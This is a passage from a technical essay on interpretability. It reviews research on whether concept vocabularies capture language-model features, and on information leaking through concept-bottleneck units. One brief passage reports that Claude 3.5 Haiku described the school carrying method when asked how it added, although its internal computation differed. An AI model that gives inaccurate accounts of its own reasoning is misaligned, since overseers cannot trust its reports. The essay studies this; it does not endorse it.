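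Rudin's best evidence comes from structured records whose columns already mean something. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. A three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes is about as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results improved accuracy far more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

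The formula for the loss from a missing distinction fits these results. When the input is a person's age and criminal record, the vocabulary is almost the same as the input, so it can miss little. Text doesn't come with a short list of meaningful columns. For images, Rudin made the weaker claim that some forms of interpretability are possible without losing accuracy, and the article is about high-stakes decisions. It shows that the trade-off doesn't always hold, but leaves open whether it holds for language models.

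In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) describes how Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, expected interpretability to change as models get stronger. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models get stronger still, their concepts become crisper, and Olah expected this to continue until roughly human-level performance. Beyond that point, he thought they would stay crisp but become increasingly alien to people.

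The rising part of the curve was based on Olah's experience with image classifiers, where the stronger InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, but the fall at the end was a guess. Hubinger, who warned that the article was his own interpretation of Olah's views, suspected that the fall came from assuming that people interpret the model unaided, and that it might not occur if they had AI assistance.

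On this view, a chosen vocabulary should fit better for a while and then start to fail. Guide Labs reports that its concept layer adds a small, fixed offset to how loss improves with compute, and no growing penalty. The offset doesn't measure how much the concepts miss, because Steerling-8B's residual term carries whatever they leave out. The result therefore doesn't rule out a growing gap.

People might still be able to name alien abstractions. Olah speculated that the Go program AlphaGo Zero must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could learn them with effort. If so, a vocabulary could still cover models stronger than people, but each new entry would take longer to understand. Abstractions also need not become alien in every domain at once, since a model can be far better than people at Go and worse at something else.

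## Whether models use features that humans have no words for

A feature can lack a name for several reasons, and most of them are no obstacle to a concept vocabulary. The features in question fall into four grades, according to what a person would need in order to grasp them:

1. A short description. Everyday English has no word for the ending that "don't" and "can't" share, but anyone can follow that description.
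2. A technical definition. "Standard deviation" means nothing to most people until someone explains the formula.
3. Examples. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the phone, but they can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.
4. Something people don't have. However many examples they study, no person can learn the feature.

The only features that no human vocabulary can cover are those that people can't learn. If people can learn a feature from examples, they can invent a name for it and use the examples in place of a definition. The name won't help anyone who hasn't studied the examples, which is a problem for an auditor who has only an afternoon.

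### Adding on a helix

Arithmetic is a good place to look for unfamiliar features, because people know exactly what the model has to compute but nobody told it how. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the hidden state at a number a has roughly the form

h(a) ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]  with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

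where C is a table of fitted values. The first entry grows steadily with a. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle that repeats every T numbers, and a line combined with a circle makes a helix. The circle for T = 10 works like a clock face with ten marks. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 all land on the same mark, so the position on the circle gives the last digit. The circle for T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

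On a clock with ten marks, adding 5 to 7 means turning the hand 5 marks on from 7, which brings it to 2, the last digit of 12. In GPT-J, the model studied most closely, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for the two numbers, a and b, to the last token. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into the answer.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a problem with the wrong first number. They replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix formula's value for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average. Inserting the real hidden state raised it by 8.34, and inserting a polynomial approximation with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09.

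Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that turns two helices into one, though they suspect that it uses trigonometric identities such as cos(a+b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The helix also did worse than a generic summary of the hidden states with the same number of dimensions when the task was to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or solve a simple equation. These hidden states may therefore contain structure that nobody has described yet. The work built on earlier research by others, which had found circular representations of numbers in very small networks in 2022 and the clock method in 2023.

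The helix needs a technical definition, but everyday terms cover much of what it encodes, such as a number's size, its last digit and whether it is even. A concept vocabulary has to name what the hidden state represents rather than its format, so it could use units such as "ends in 5" and "about 90" here even if nobody had ever noticed the helix.

### Adding with lookup features

Researchers at Anthropic found units much like these in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's feed-forward networks with an approximation built from 30 million features and traced which features affected which. For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" leading to "the sum is near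 92". The other works out the last digit, with a lookup feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the usual school method of carrying the one.

A short phrase can describe the lookup feature, but finding that phrase took some work. Lindsey and colleagues plotted when features were active across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The lookup feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and should end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because a volume's year is its number plus the year before the journal began. Replacing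 it with the lookup feature for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998. Someone who had seen only the references might have labelled the feature "academic citations".

The helix and the lookup features come from different models, but the two explanations may be compatible. Cutting a circle with ten marks into pieces would give features that each respond to certain last digits. Lindsey and colleagues themselves describe the clock method as one of the mechanisms that support addition in language models. The same computation could therefore have correct descriptions in more than one vocabulary.

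### Counting characters in a line

Old emails, court rulings and source code often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the line breaks, a model has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, subtract that from the usual width, and check whether the next word fits. People do this by eye, but the model receives only tokens, without character counts.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break a line of text. Ten features track the number of characters since the last line break, each active over its own range, such as about 35 to 55 characters or about 45 to 65. The average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variation. Certain attention heads rotate this curve against a similar one for the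 line width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

Two kinds of experiment support this account. Overwriting the count in the hidden states changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also noticed that some counting heads respond to "@@", a marker in lists of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose, where it means nothing, disrupted the model's prediction of the line break.

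At first the team used only probes and interventions, and they made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They hadn't thought to separate the length of the current line from the width of the document, and they didn't expect the model to represent the width only at line breaks. Even probing for the right quantity could mislead them. A linear probe for the character count explains 98.5 percent of its variance, but the model doesn't store the count along a single line.

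Dozens of the features that Gurnee and colleagues found seemed at first to be vaguely about line breaks. The differences between these features became clear only when the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths. The researchers say the geometric analysis takes a lot of their time, and they still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, compares position features with automatically written descriptions and finds cases where the descriptions fail.

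As with addition, the geometry needs a technical definition, while "characters since the last line break" is easy to understand. But hardly anyone would have put that concept on a list in advance. A list of topics such as Atlas is unlikely to include it, and an expert writing a list from scratch would probably miss it too. People could name the feature once they had found it, so the problem is failing to anticipate it, which affects fixed lists much more than names that people add afterwards.

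A label for each unit would still not quite capture the computation. For most character counts, two or three of the ten features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. A yes/no unit for "35 to 55 characters" would lose that precision. Gurnee and colleagues add that breaking one smooth curve into many features makes the computation harder to follow than necessary, which they call a "complexity tax". Lindsey and colleagues report a similar problem for the model as a whole, since faithfully describing its response to even a simple prompt seems to require an enormous graph of causes. People could therefore have a good name for every feature in a computation and still find the whole too big to understand.

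### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Many features of language models can be described in words, which is unsurprising because the models learn from human writing. A better place to look for concepts unfamiliar to humans is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing only against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network evaluates positions and proposes moves, and a search explores possible continuations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. An earlier version of the paper appeared in 2023.

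They started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, close in strength, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they took the continuation that the search chose and one or more that it rated lower. Call the network's hidden states after t moves z_t⁺ for the chosen continuation and z_t⁻ for a worse one. They then looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

v · z_t⁺ > v · z_t⁻

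at every step. A vector like this points towards something that the chosen plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

This produces many vectors, many of which represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters. The first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. They chose a version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

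The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from directions found in AlphaZero's games and from directions found in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors, so under 2 percent of the original vectors survived both filters. A concept can pass this test without being new to people, since the test only compares how well directions from the two sets of games reconstruct it in AlphaZero's hidden states.

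The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no names or explanations for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
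| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 out of 51 (47 percent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because eight gains and two losses should give at least about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain would still be more than twice as large as a standard error of 0.3.

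The bigger problem is that it is hard to tell what the players learned. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely because grandmasters already routinely search for non-obvious ideas. They present the study as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

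One concept shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster played a natural developing move with a bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for a queen sacrifice to work a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, White made a quiet queen move to prepare to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king.

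Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals. That description would fit a good deal of strong chess, and they admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. If the concept caused that improvement, people can currently learn this feature only from examples. The researchers linked it to known concepts such as control of space, which might become the start of a definition.

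The best candidates for AlphaZero concepts that humans can't learn are the five on which no player improved. But players had limited time and only about four puzzles per concept before the teaching and four after. Much better evidence would be a concept that another network learns easily but strong players still can't apply after months of good teaching, though even that would show only that one way of teaching had failed.

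### Protein features without annotations

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and not from anything people wrote about proteins. Researchers can extract features from these models and compare them with databases of known protein parts. A feature that matches nothing in the databases may seem to be beyond human concepts.

The databases are far from complete, though. As of 2025, one of the standard catalogues listed only about 350 motifs, which are short sequence patterns associated with a function. Adding a motif by experiment is slow because it means finding protein regions that do the same job and lining them up to see what they share. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* searches a protein language model for motifs without labels.

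An unmatched feature could therefore be a real motif that nobody has catalogued or an artefact of the method. We can't tell which from the lack of a match, and we can't conclude that biologists would be unable to understand the feature. If experiments linked it to a function, biologists would give it a technical definition like any other motif, but until then it has no clear place on the scale.

### Natural abstractions

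The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect most features to be learnable. The hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarised by a few quantities, and that very different minds tend to settle on the same summaries. A litre of gas, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but only its temperature, pressure and a few other quantities matter to almost anything outside the container. If the hypothesis is true, a capable model should develop concepts close to ours, at least for the parts of the world that people also deal with.

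AlphaZero provides some of the best evidence for this idea. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes can accurately read many human chess concepts from the trained network, although it never saw a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. A method that decomposes the hidden states without labels also found several factors that people could interpret. The hard-to-describe concepts came from AlphaZero too, so it seems to share many concepts with human players and to have others as well.

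Some evidence from language models supports this. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices in all three models they tested. Gurnee and colleagues found very similar character-counting features in dictionaries of different sizes, so these features probably don't result from one particular way of dividing up the hidden states. Lindsey and colleagues compared paragraphs with their French and Chinese translations and found that the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku use many of the same features across languages. A smaller model shared fewer, so this kind of abstraction may increase with capability.

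However, models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. For example, three models can all store numbers on a helix that no person has ever used to add. The models also learn from overlapping collections of human text, so their agreement could reflect what people write as much as how the world is. AlphaZero avoids this objection, but chess is a small domain with fixed rules.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. It fits Olah's guess that concepts become stranger as ability grows, but there are more ordinary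 explanations. The last layers have to produce a move and may no longer have to represent the reasons for it. The concepts could also still be present in a form that the test doesn't detect.

Different models don't always learn the same methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that even one-layer networks can learn at least two methods for modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Models that split numbers into separate digits must also need extra steps to recombine the digits. In Llama 3.1-8B, the helix representing the sum had less effect on the answer than in the other two models, although Llama was by far the most accurate of the three.

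The natural abstraction hypothesis looks partly right. It explains why so many features have sensible descriptions, but it doesn't imply that every useful distinction will have one. It is weakest where a model is better than people, because people may never have needed the distinctions the model uses there.

### The selection problem

Nearly all the features described in published work are ones that someone managed to understand, so published work is a poor guide to how common features that people can't understand are. Suppose a model has 1,000 important features and people can understand 250 of them. Researchers who publish a dozen clear examples would write much the same papers if people could understand all 1,000.

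Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are a biased sample of successes. One of their best-known findings is that the model chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line, but they found features for such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. When the method works, they can usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests.

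The choice of task adds to the bias. Addition has a known answer and a known structure, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only numbers that each model reads as a single token. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying things that a model does consistently well and that researchers can easily check. Their advice is sensible for making progress, but it steers researchers away from the features most likely to be hard to describe. They also expect their geometric approach to become difficult for concepts more complicated than a single known quantity. Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts but discarded any that a second network couldn't learn.

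A failure of the method does not show that the model used a feature humans have no words for. Lindsey and colleagues' approximation leaves out part of what the feed-forward networks do and takes the attention patterns as given, so the method can fail on a prompt because the important step happened in one of those places. A feature that looks meaningless after a few minutes of study may also become interpretable with the right test, as the line-break features did.

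A fair estimate of how many features humans have no words for would need a random sample of features, weighted by how much they affect the model's output. Experts could spend a fixed amount of time describing each feature, then try to predict when it will be active in new text. If they failed, other people could try to learn to recognize the feature from examples alone. None of the studies above did this, so although nobody has shown that any feature is unlearnable, it is unknown how rare such features are. The studies also examined language models from 2024 or earlier, which are much weaker than today's frontier models. The newer models are more likely to exceed people in ways that might produce unfamiliar concepts.

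## How information leaks through named concepts

Distinctions that a vocabulary leaves out can still reach the output through units labelled as something else. This can happen without anyone designing it, because a soft unit passes on a number, while its label covers only whether the concept is present.

### How the number comes to carry more than the label

A soft unit computes a score that is positive if the input looks like a "yes" and negative if it looks like a "no". A sigmoid function converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. The size of the score depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance varies with many properties of the input besides the concept. Training on the concept pushes all the "no" values towards 0 but leaves small differences between them. The rest of the network trains on the final task and can lower its loss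 by using any difference that helps, while the unit's label stays the same.

The test with uninformative concepts in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* is simple enough to follow by hand. Points on a plane form four clusters at different heights. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper half, and the right answer, A or B, alternates from one cluster to the next. The values in the last column are only an illustration of what a unit might output:

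| Height | In the upper half? | Right answer | Value of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | B | 0.98 |
| 1 | yes | A | 0.88 |
| −1 | no | B | 0.12 |
| −2 | no | A | 0.02 |

Knowing the true concept value doesn't help predict whether a point is an A or a B, because each half of the plane contains as many As as Bs. But the unit gives each cluster its own value, so a classifier can make the prediction by looking up past examples with similar values. Such a classifier was right 86 percent of the time with soft values and 50 percent with hard ones. In another version, where the concept was absent from every point, it was right 98 percent of the time with soft values and 47 percent with hard ones.

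A linear final step can add up small differences across many units, but it couldn't use the single unit in the table because the answers alternate as the value rises.

### Odd and even from units for 4 and 5

The best-known case is in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues built a bottleneck with two units, "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and used it to predict whether handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset were odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so someone who knew only the correct concept values could do no better than guess.

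The first network learned to predict the two concepts without any information about parity. The researchers then froze it and trained a second network to predict parity from its two outputs. The second network was right 69 percent of the time.

To find out why, Mahinpei and colleagues computed the direction along which the images vary most. An image's position along this direction alone predicts parity with 86 percent accuracy. The values of the "4" unit correlated with that position at −0.72, and those of the "5" unit at −0.67. Both units in effect roughly measured the digit's overall look, and the second network learned which looks go with odd numbers.

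The case is extreme, since a network trained without any 4s can't learn what its "4" unit should respond to. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* repeats the test with units for 3 and 4, both with and without those digits in the data. When the digits are present, perfect units would give 60 percent accuracy, because they determine the parity of a fifth of the images and the rest must be guessed. Accuracy was 59.6 percent with hard units and 64.2 percent with soft units. Leakage therefore added less than 5 percentage points in this more realistic version, compared with about 17 when the digits were missing.

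Leaky units can even lead to more accurate predictions than the true concept values. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, on synthetic data, a network predicted the answer with 74.5 percent accuracy from the true values of three concepts, but with 95.9 percent accuracy from the outputs of a concept detector that was only 87 percent accurate. Restricting the detector's outputs to between 0 and 1 lowered the network's accuracy to 89.5 percent, although the concepts and the task were the same. High accuracy through a bottleneck is therefore poor evidence that the concepts suit the task.

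### Task leakage and inter-concept leakage

The extra information in a unit can concern the final answer or another concept. Let c_i be the true yes/no value of concept i, ĉ_i the soft value of its unit, and y the answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines the two cases as

task leakage: I(ĉ_i; y) > I(c_i; y)

inter-concept leakage: I(ĉ_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)

where I is again mutual information, but without a condition. The comparison with the true value matters because concepts overlap. A bird with dark feathers is likely to have black wings, so a unit for dark feathers can say something about wings without leaking. It leaks only if it says more than the true value would.

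*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that, so it can learn to encode signs of spread in the unit for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also overwrites those signs, and the recommendation may change for a reason that has nothing to do with grade.

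Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure for the whole bottleneck:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once all the true concept values are known, and H(y | ĉ, c) is what remains once the soft values are known too. Researchers can estimate the difference by training one classifier on the true values and another on both sets, then comparing their average losses. In the digit experiment the true values never change, so H(y | c) is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. An accuracy of 69 percent requires the two units to supply at least 0.07 of those nats.

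The new measure counts only information that helps predict the answer, so it measures task leakage. It is narrower than the earlier requirement that a unit be minimal, which rules out extra information of any kind. It also ignores a unit that duplicates another listed concept, because c already includes that concept's true value.

Makonnen and colleagues tested this measure of leakage on synthetic data in which they could set the true amount. The estimates mostly fell as the leakage decreased, but some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The estimates also depended on the type of classifier, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, was the most reliable.

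The measure would be harder to apply to a language model, where the "true" concept values come from software. If the software misses the sarcasm in a review but the concept unit detects it, the measure can count the correct detection as leakage.

Ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two networks on pictures of simple shapes, and both got essentially every concept and answer right. They then replaced the soft concept values with the true ones, which should have made no difference. One network stayed at 100 percent accuracy, but the other fell to about 33 percent. The network that fell had been trained with a tenth as much weight on the concept loss, and its final step had come to rely on the exact decimals of those soft values.

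### Concepts that should be useless

A direct way to look for leakage is to give a network concepts that shouldn't help it predict the answer. Debole and colleagues rank a model's concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. Starting with the weakest concepts and gradually adding stronger ones, they train one classifier on the true values and another on the model's predicted values. If the classifier trained on predicted values does better, the units for those concepts contain information that the concepts themselves don't.

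Mahinpei and colleagues went further and used concepts with no meaning at all. They drew random planes through the space of images and labelled each image by which side of a plane it fell on. The task was again parity, this time for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Number of random concepts | Hard values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
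| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that worked directly from the pixels scored 99 percent, so a hundred meaningless soft concepts captured most of the images' information about parity.

The units don't even need training, because enough random directions preserve all the information in a hidden state. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a theorem about bottlenecks whose units are random weighted sums of a hidden state. Suppose that the hidden state has d numbers, that there are k random units, and that a linear classifier with weights w works well on the full hidden state. Then a linear classifier on the random units can copy its output with an average squared error of at most

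σ² ‖w‖² (1 − k/d)

where σ² is the largest variance of the hidden states along any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as k grows and reaches zero when k equals d.

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a fair test of concepts only if each answer depends on a few of them. They compare methods at an average of five units with non-zero weights per class. Their method, VLG-CBM, trains its units on concept labels from an object detector, which has to locate each concept in the picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, VLG-CBM's accuracy at that average was 59.7 percent, compared with 18 percent for random units. Across averages of 5 to 30 units per class, mean accuracy was 62.7 percent for VLG-CBM and 39.6 percent for random units.

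The limit works less well in other settings. On the bird photographs, with a different underlying image network, five random units per species gave 68.9 percent accuracy, 7 points below VLG-CBM and 15 points above Label-free CBM, an earlier method with named concepts. The random units probably did this well because the image network had already separated the species well, so almost any few measurements of its hidden state were informative. Five continuous values can also carry much more information than five yes/no facts.

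A short list of top concepts can also mislead by leaving out concepts that affect the prediction. Srivastava and colleagues took three earlier methods and deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, which changed between 49 and 98 percent of the predictions. The same test changed 0.12 percent of predictions for VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use five weights per species.

### What the remedies cost

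#### Hard concepts

Rounding every value to yes or no removes the decimals, but these hard values still reached 78 percent accuracy in the table of random concepts. Each yes/no answer places an image on one side of a plane, and a hundred together confine it to a small region. Handwritten digits vary in relatively few ways, so images in the same region usually have the same parity. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take.

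Parisini and colleagues say the opposite, that hard units can't leak if the final step is trained separately from them. The disagreement is largely about what counts as leakage. Suppose it is defined as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the reported concepts ĉ add about the answer y once the true concepts c are known. If every hard unit reports its concept correctly, ĉ equals c and this quantity is zero. The information about parity is then in the true labels themselves, although a person who read a hundred of them wouldn't notice it. Hard units leak only when they make mistakes and the pattern of mistakes depends on the answer. The parity result still matters for a large vocabulary, because thousands of correct yes/no labels can identify a passage almost uniquely, and a classifier can use that combination while ignoring what the concepts mean.

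Hard values also discard uncertainty. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* includes a data set where one of the two answers is correct exactly when the concept can't be determined. Soft units scored 99.7 percent on it and hard units scored 51.9 percent. The proposed fix is to run the concept network several times with a random selection of neurons switched off, round each result to yes or no, and use the share of yes votes. This raised accuracy to 95.2 percent, while accuracy stayed near 50 percent on the data sets where the concepts were useless. But the share is still a number between 0 and 1, so it could in principle leak information on harder data.

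That data set also shows a weakness in the definition of leakage. A value of 0.5 there accurately indicates that the concept is unclear, but because it also helps to predict the answer, I(y; ĉ | c) counts it as leakage. For a concept like sarcasm, where readers often disagree, the measure would count some uncertainty that people want the unit to express.

#### Independent training and stronger supervision

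If the final step trains only on the true concept values, it never learns to use the decimals in the concept network's outputs. But it also can't adapt to how the concept network actually behaves. In Koh and colleagues' bird task, the independent model, which is trained this way, made more mistakes than the joint model.

The loss of accuracy is larger when the concept list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five data sets and trained classifiers on the true values of the remaining concepts. Accuracy fell from essentially 100 percent to about 84 percent on the bird and skin-lesion sets, and to between 66 and 79 percent on three synthetic sets. Without leakage or a side channel, a bottleneck can do little better, however well its units detect the concepts.

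Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concept loss more weight in joint training reduces leakage, but that leakage levels off above zero. It leveled off at a higher value for units that output unrestricted scores than for units that output probabilities. With a weight of more than about 10, the network may fail to learn the task.

Leakage also increased when the concept list was incomplete (in 14 of 15 comparisons) and when the final step was linear but the task required combining concepts non-linearly (in 7 of 9). In the second case, the network stores the missing combinations in the units, and stronger concept supervision generally didn't make up for the linear step. A linear final step makes each contribution easy to read but can make its label less accurate.

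#### Penalties on shared information

Researchers can also train units to share less information. Mahinpei and colleagues examined concept whitening, which removes the correlations between units. They applied it to a model that classified digits from 1 to 6 as below 4 or not, with named concepts for 1 and 2 but not for 3. The units were uncorrelated, but each could still be used to predict any of the three concepts.

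Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. If u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² are uncorrelated, although u determines u². Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising mutual information instead, which would catch such cases, but mutual information is hard to estimate for units with many dimensions. Minimising it is also the wrong goal for concepts that go together in the world, such as "rain" and "umbrella", because a network that made them independent would have to represent at least one of them inaccurately.

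#### Declared side channels

An unnamed unit is another place where a network can store the missing information. To test whether networks use it this way, Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent concepts in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are present. With the true values of only two concepts, the best possible accuracy is 75 percent. A joint network with two soft units, trained on those same two concepts, scored above 90 percent.

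The researchers measured how well each unit predicted the missing concept, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both named units scored about 0.75. They still scored about 0.69 after the researchers added an unnamed third unit, so the researchers concluded that extra space doesn't prevent leakage. But even in a network with all three concepts named, each unit scored about 0.65 on the other units' concepts. Relative to that baseline, the unnamed unit removed more than half of the leakage caused by leaving a concept off the list.

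They also report that the unnamed unit didn't consistently represent the missing concept, since its score across runs was 0.4 ± 0.4. That average is hard to interpret because the sign of an unnamed unit is arbitrary, and a score near 0 means the unit predicts the concept almost perfectly in reverse.

Makonnen and colleagues describe a stricter variant, by Havasi and others, in which both the concepts and the side channel are hard. Like any side channel, this one leaves part of each explanation unnamed.

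### The case for tolerating leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defends benign leakage, which makes up for missing concepts but stays out of the part of each unit that people edit. His network with 500 unnamed units was more accurate than the strict bottleneck and detected the named concepts about as well, scoring 93.7 percent on a measure of concept accuracy against the bottleneck's 93.9.

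To train it, he added this loss:

L_int = average of −log p(y | the bottleneck with the true concepts filled in)

To lower this loss, the network has to get the listed concepts' information from the filled-in values and the rest from elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that, under certain assumptions, a network that minimises the loss captures all the information about the answer that the concepts lack. The loss does not directly force the network to keep the two kinds of information apart, but he hypothesises that training favours simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where it always appears is simpler than encoding it a second time.

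The evidence for this is suggestive. Several leaky networks barely improved, or got worse, when he corrected their concepts. After training with the extra loss, they responded to corrections. He also trained an ordinary network without a concept loss, repeatedly overwriting some of its neurons with true concept values during training. Those neurons came to predict the concepts with a score of 81 percent, where guessing scores 50. The main results are for the bird photographs, and he reports the same trends on several other tasks.

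His definition of leakage includes side channels. In the network with 500 unnamed units, those units carry the information that the named ones lack. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people can trust a unit labelled "black wings" when the unit itself contains something else.

Responsiveness to corrections is also an imperfect test. Parisini and colleagues examined concept embedding models, which represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". Correcting a concept swaps one list for the other. Because these models train with such corrections, they can learn to put more information about the answer in whichever list is correct for the input. A correction then improves the answer partly by revealing it. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this in two of five data sets. The problem can't arise in the same way in the network with unnamed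 units, because correcting a concept there doesn't change those units.

Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside the objection that leakage is unsafe. He accepts that leaky networks may learn shortcuts or respond badly to corrections when the data change, but considers shortcuts a problem of neural networks in general. That is reasonable for a bird classifier, where accuracy is the main goal. It is less reasonable when an operator monitors a language model for dangerous behaviour, because the unlabelled information may be what the operator is looking for.

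Leakage can also help developers improve a vocabulary. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft values predict the answer much better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant or too coarse, and experts can look for better ones.

### Leakage in a concept-bottleneck language model

In the text classifiers built by Sun and colleagues, leakage comes from the labels, because the researchers scored each text zero on every concept from another category. The unit for "overpriced" was therefore trained to output zero for every positive restaurant review, including those that complained about the price. As a result, it can learn to detect negative reviews as well as complaints about price.

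One demonstration by Sun and colleagues fits this interpretation. When they switched off the "overpriced" unit, the classification of 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A second language model judged that 79 percent of these reviews clearly said that something was overpriced. The unit had also helped classify the other 564 as negative, though they contained no clear complaint about price. The second model may have misjudged some of them, but general negativity in the unit would also explain why their classification changed.

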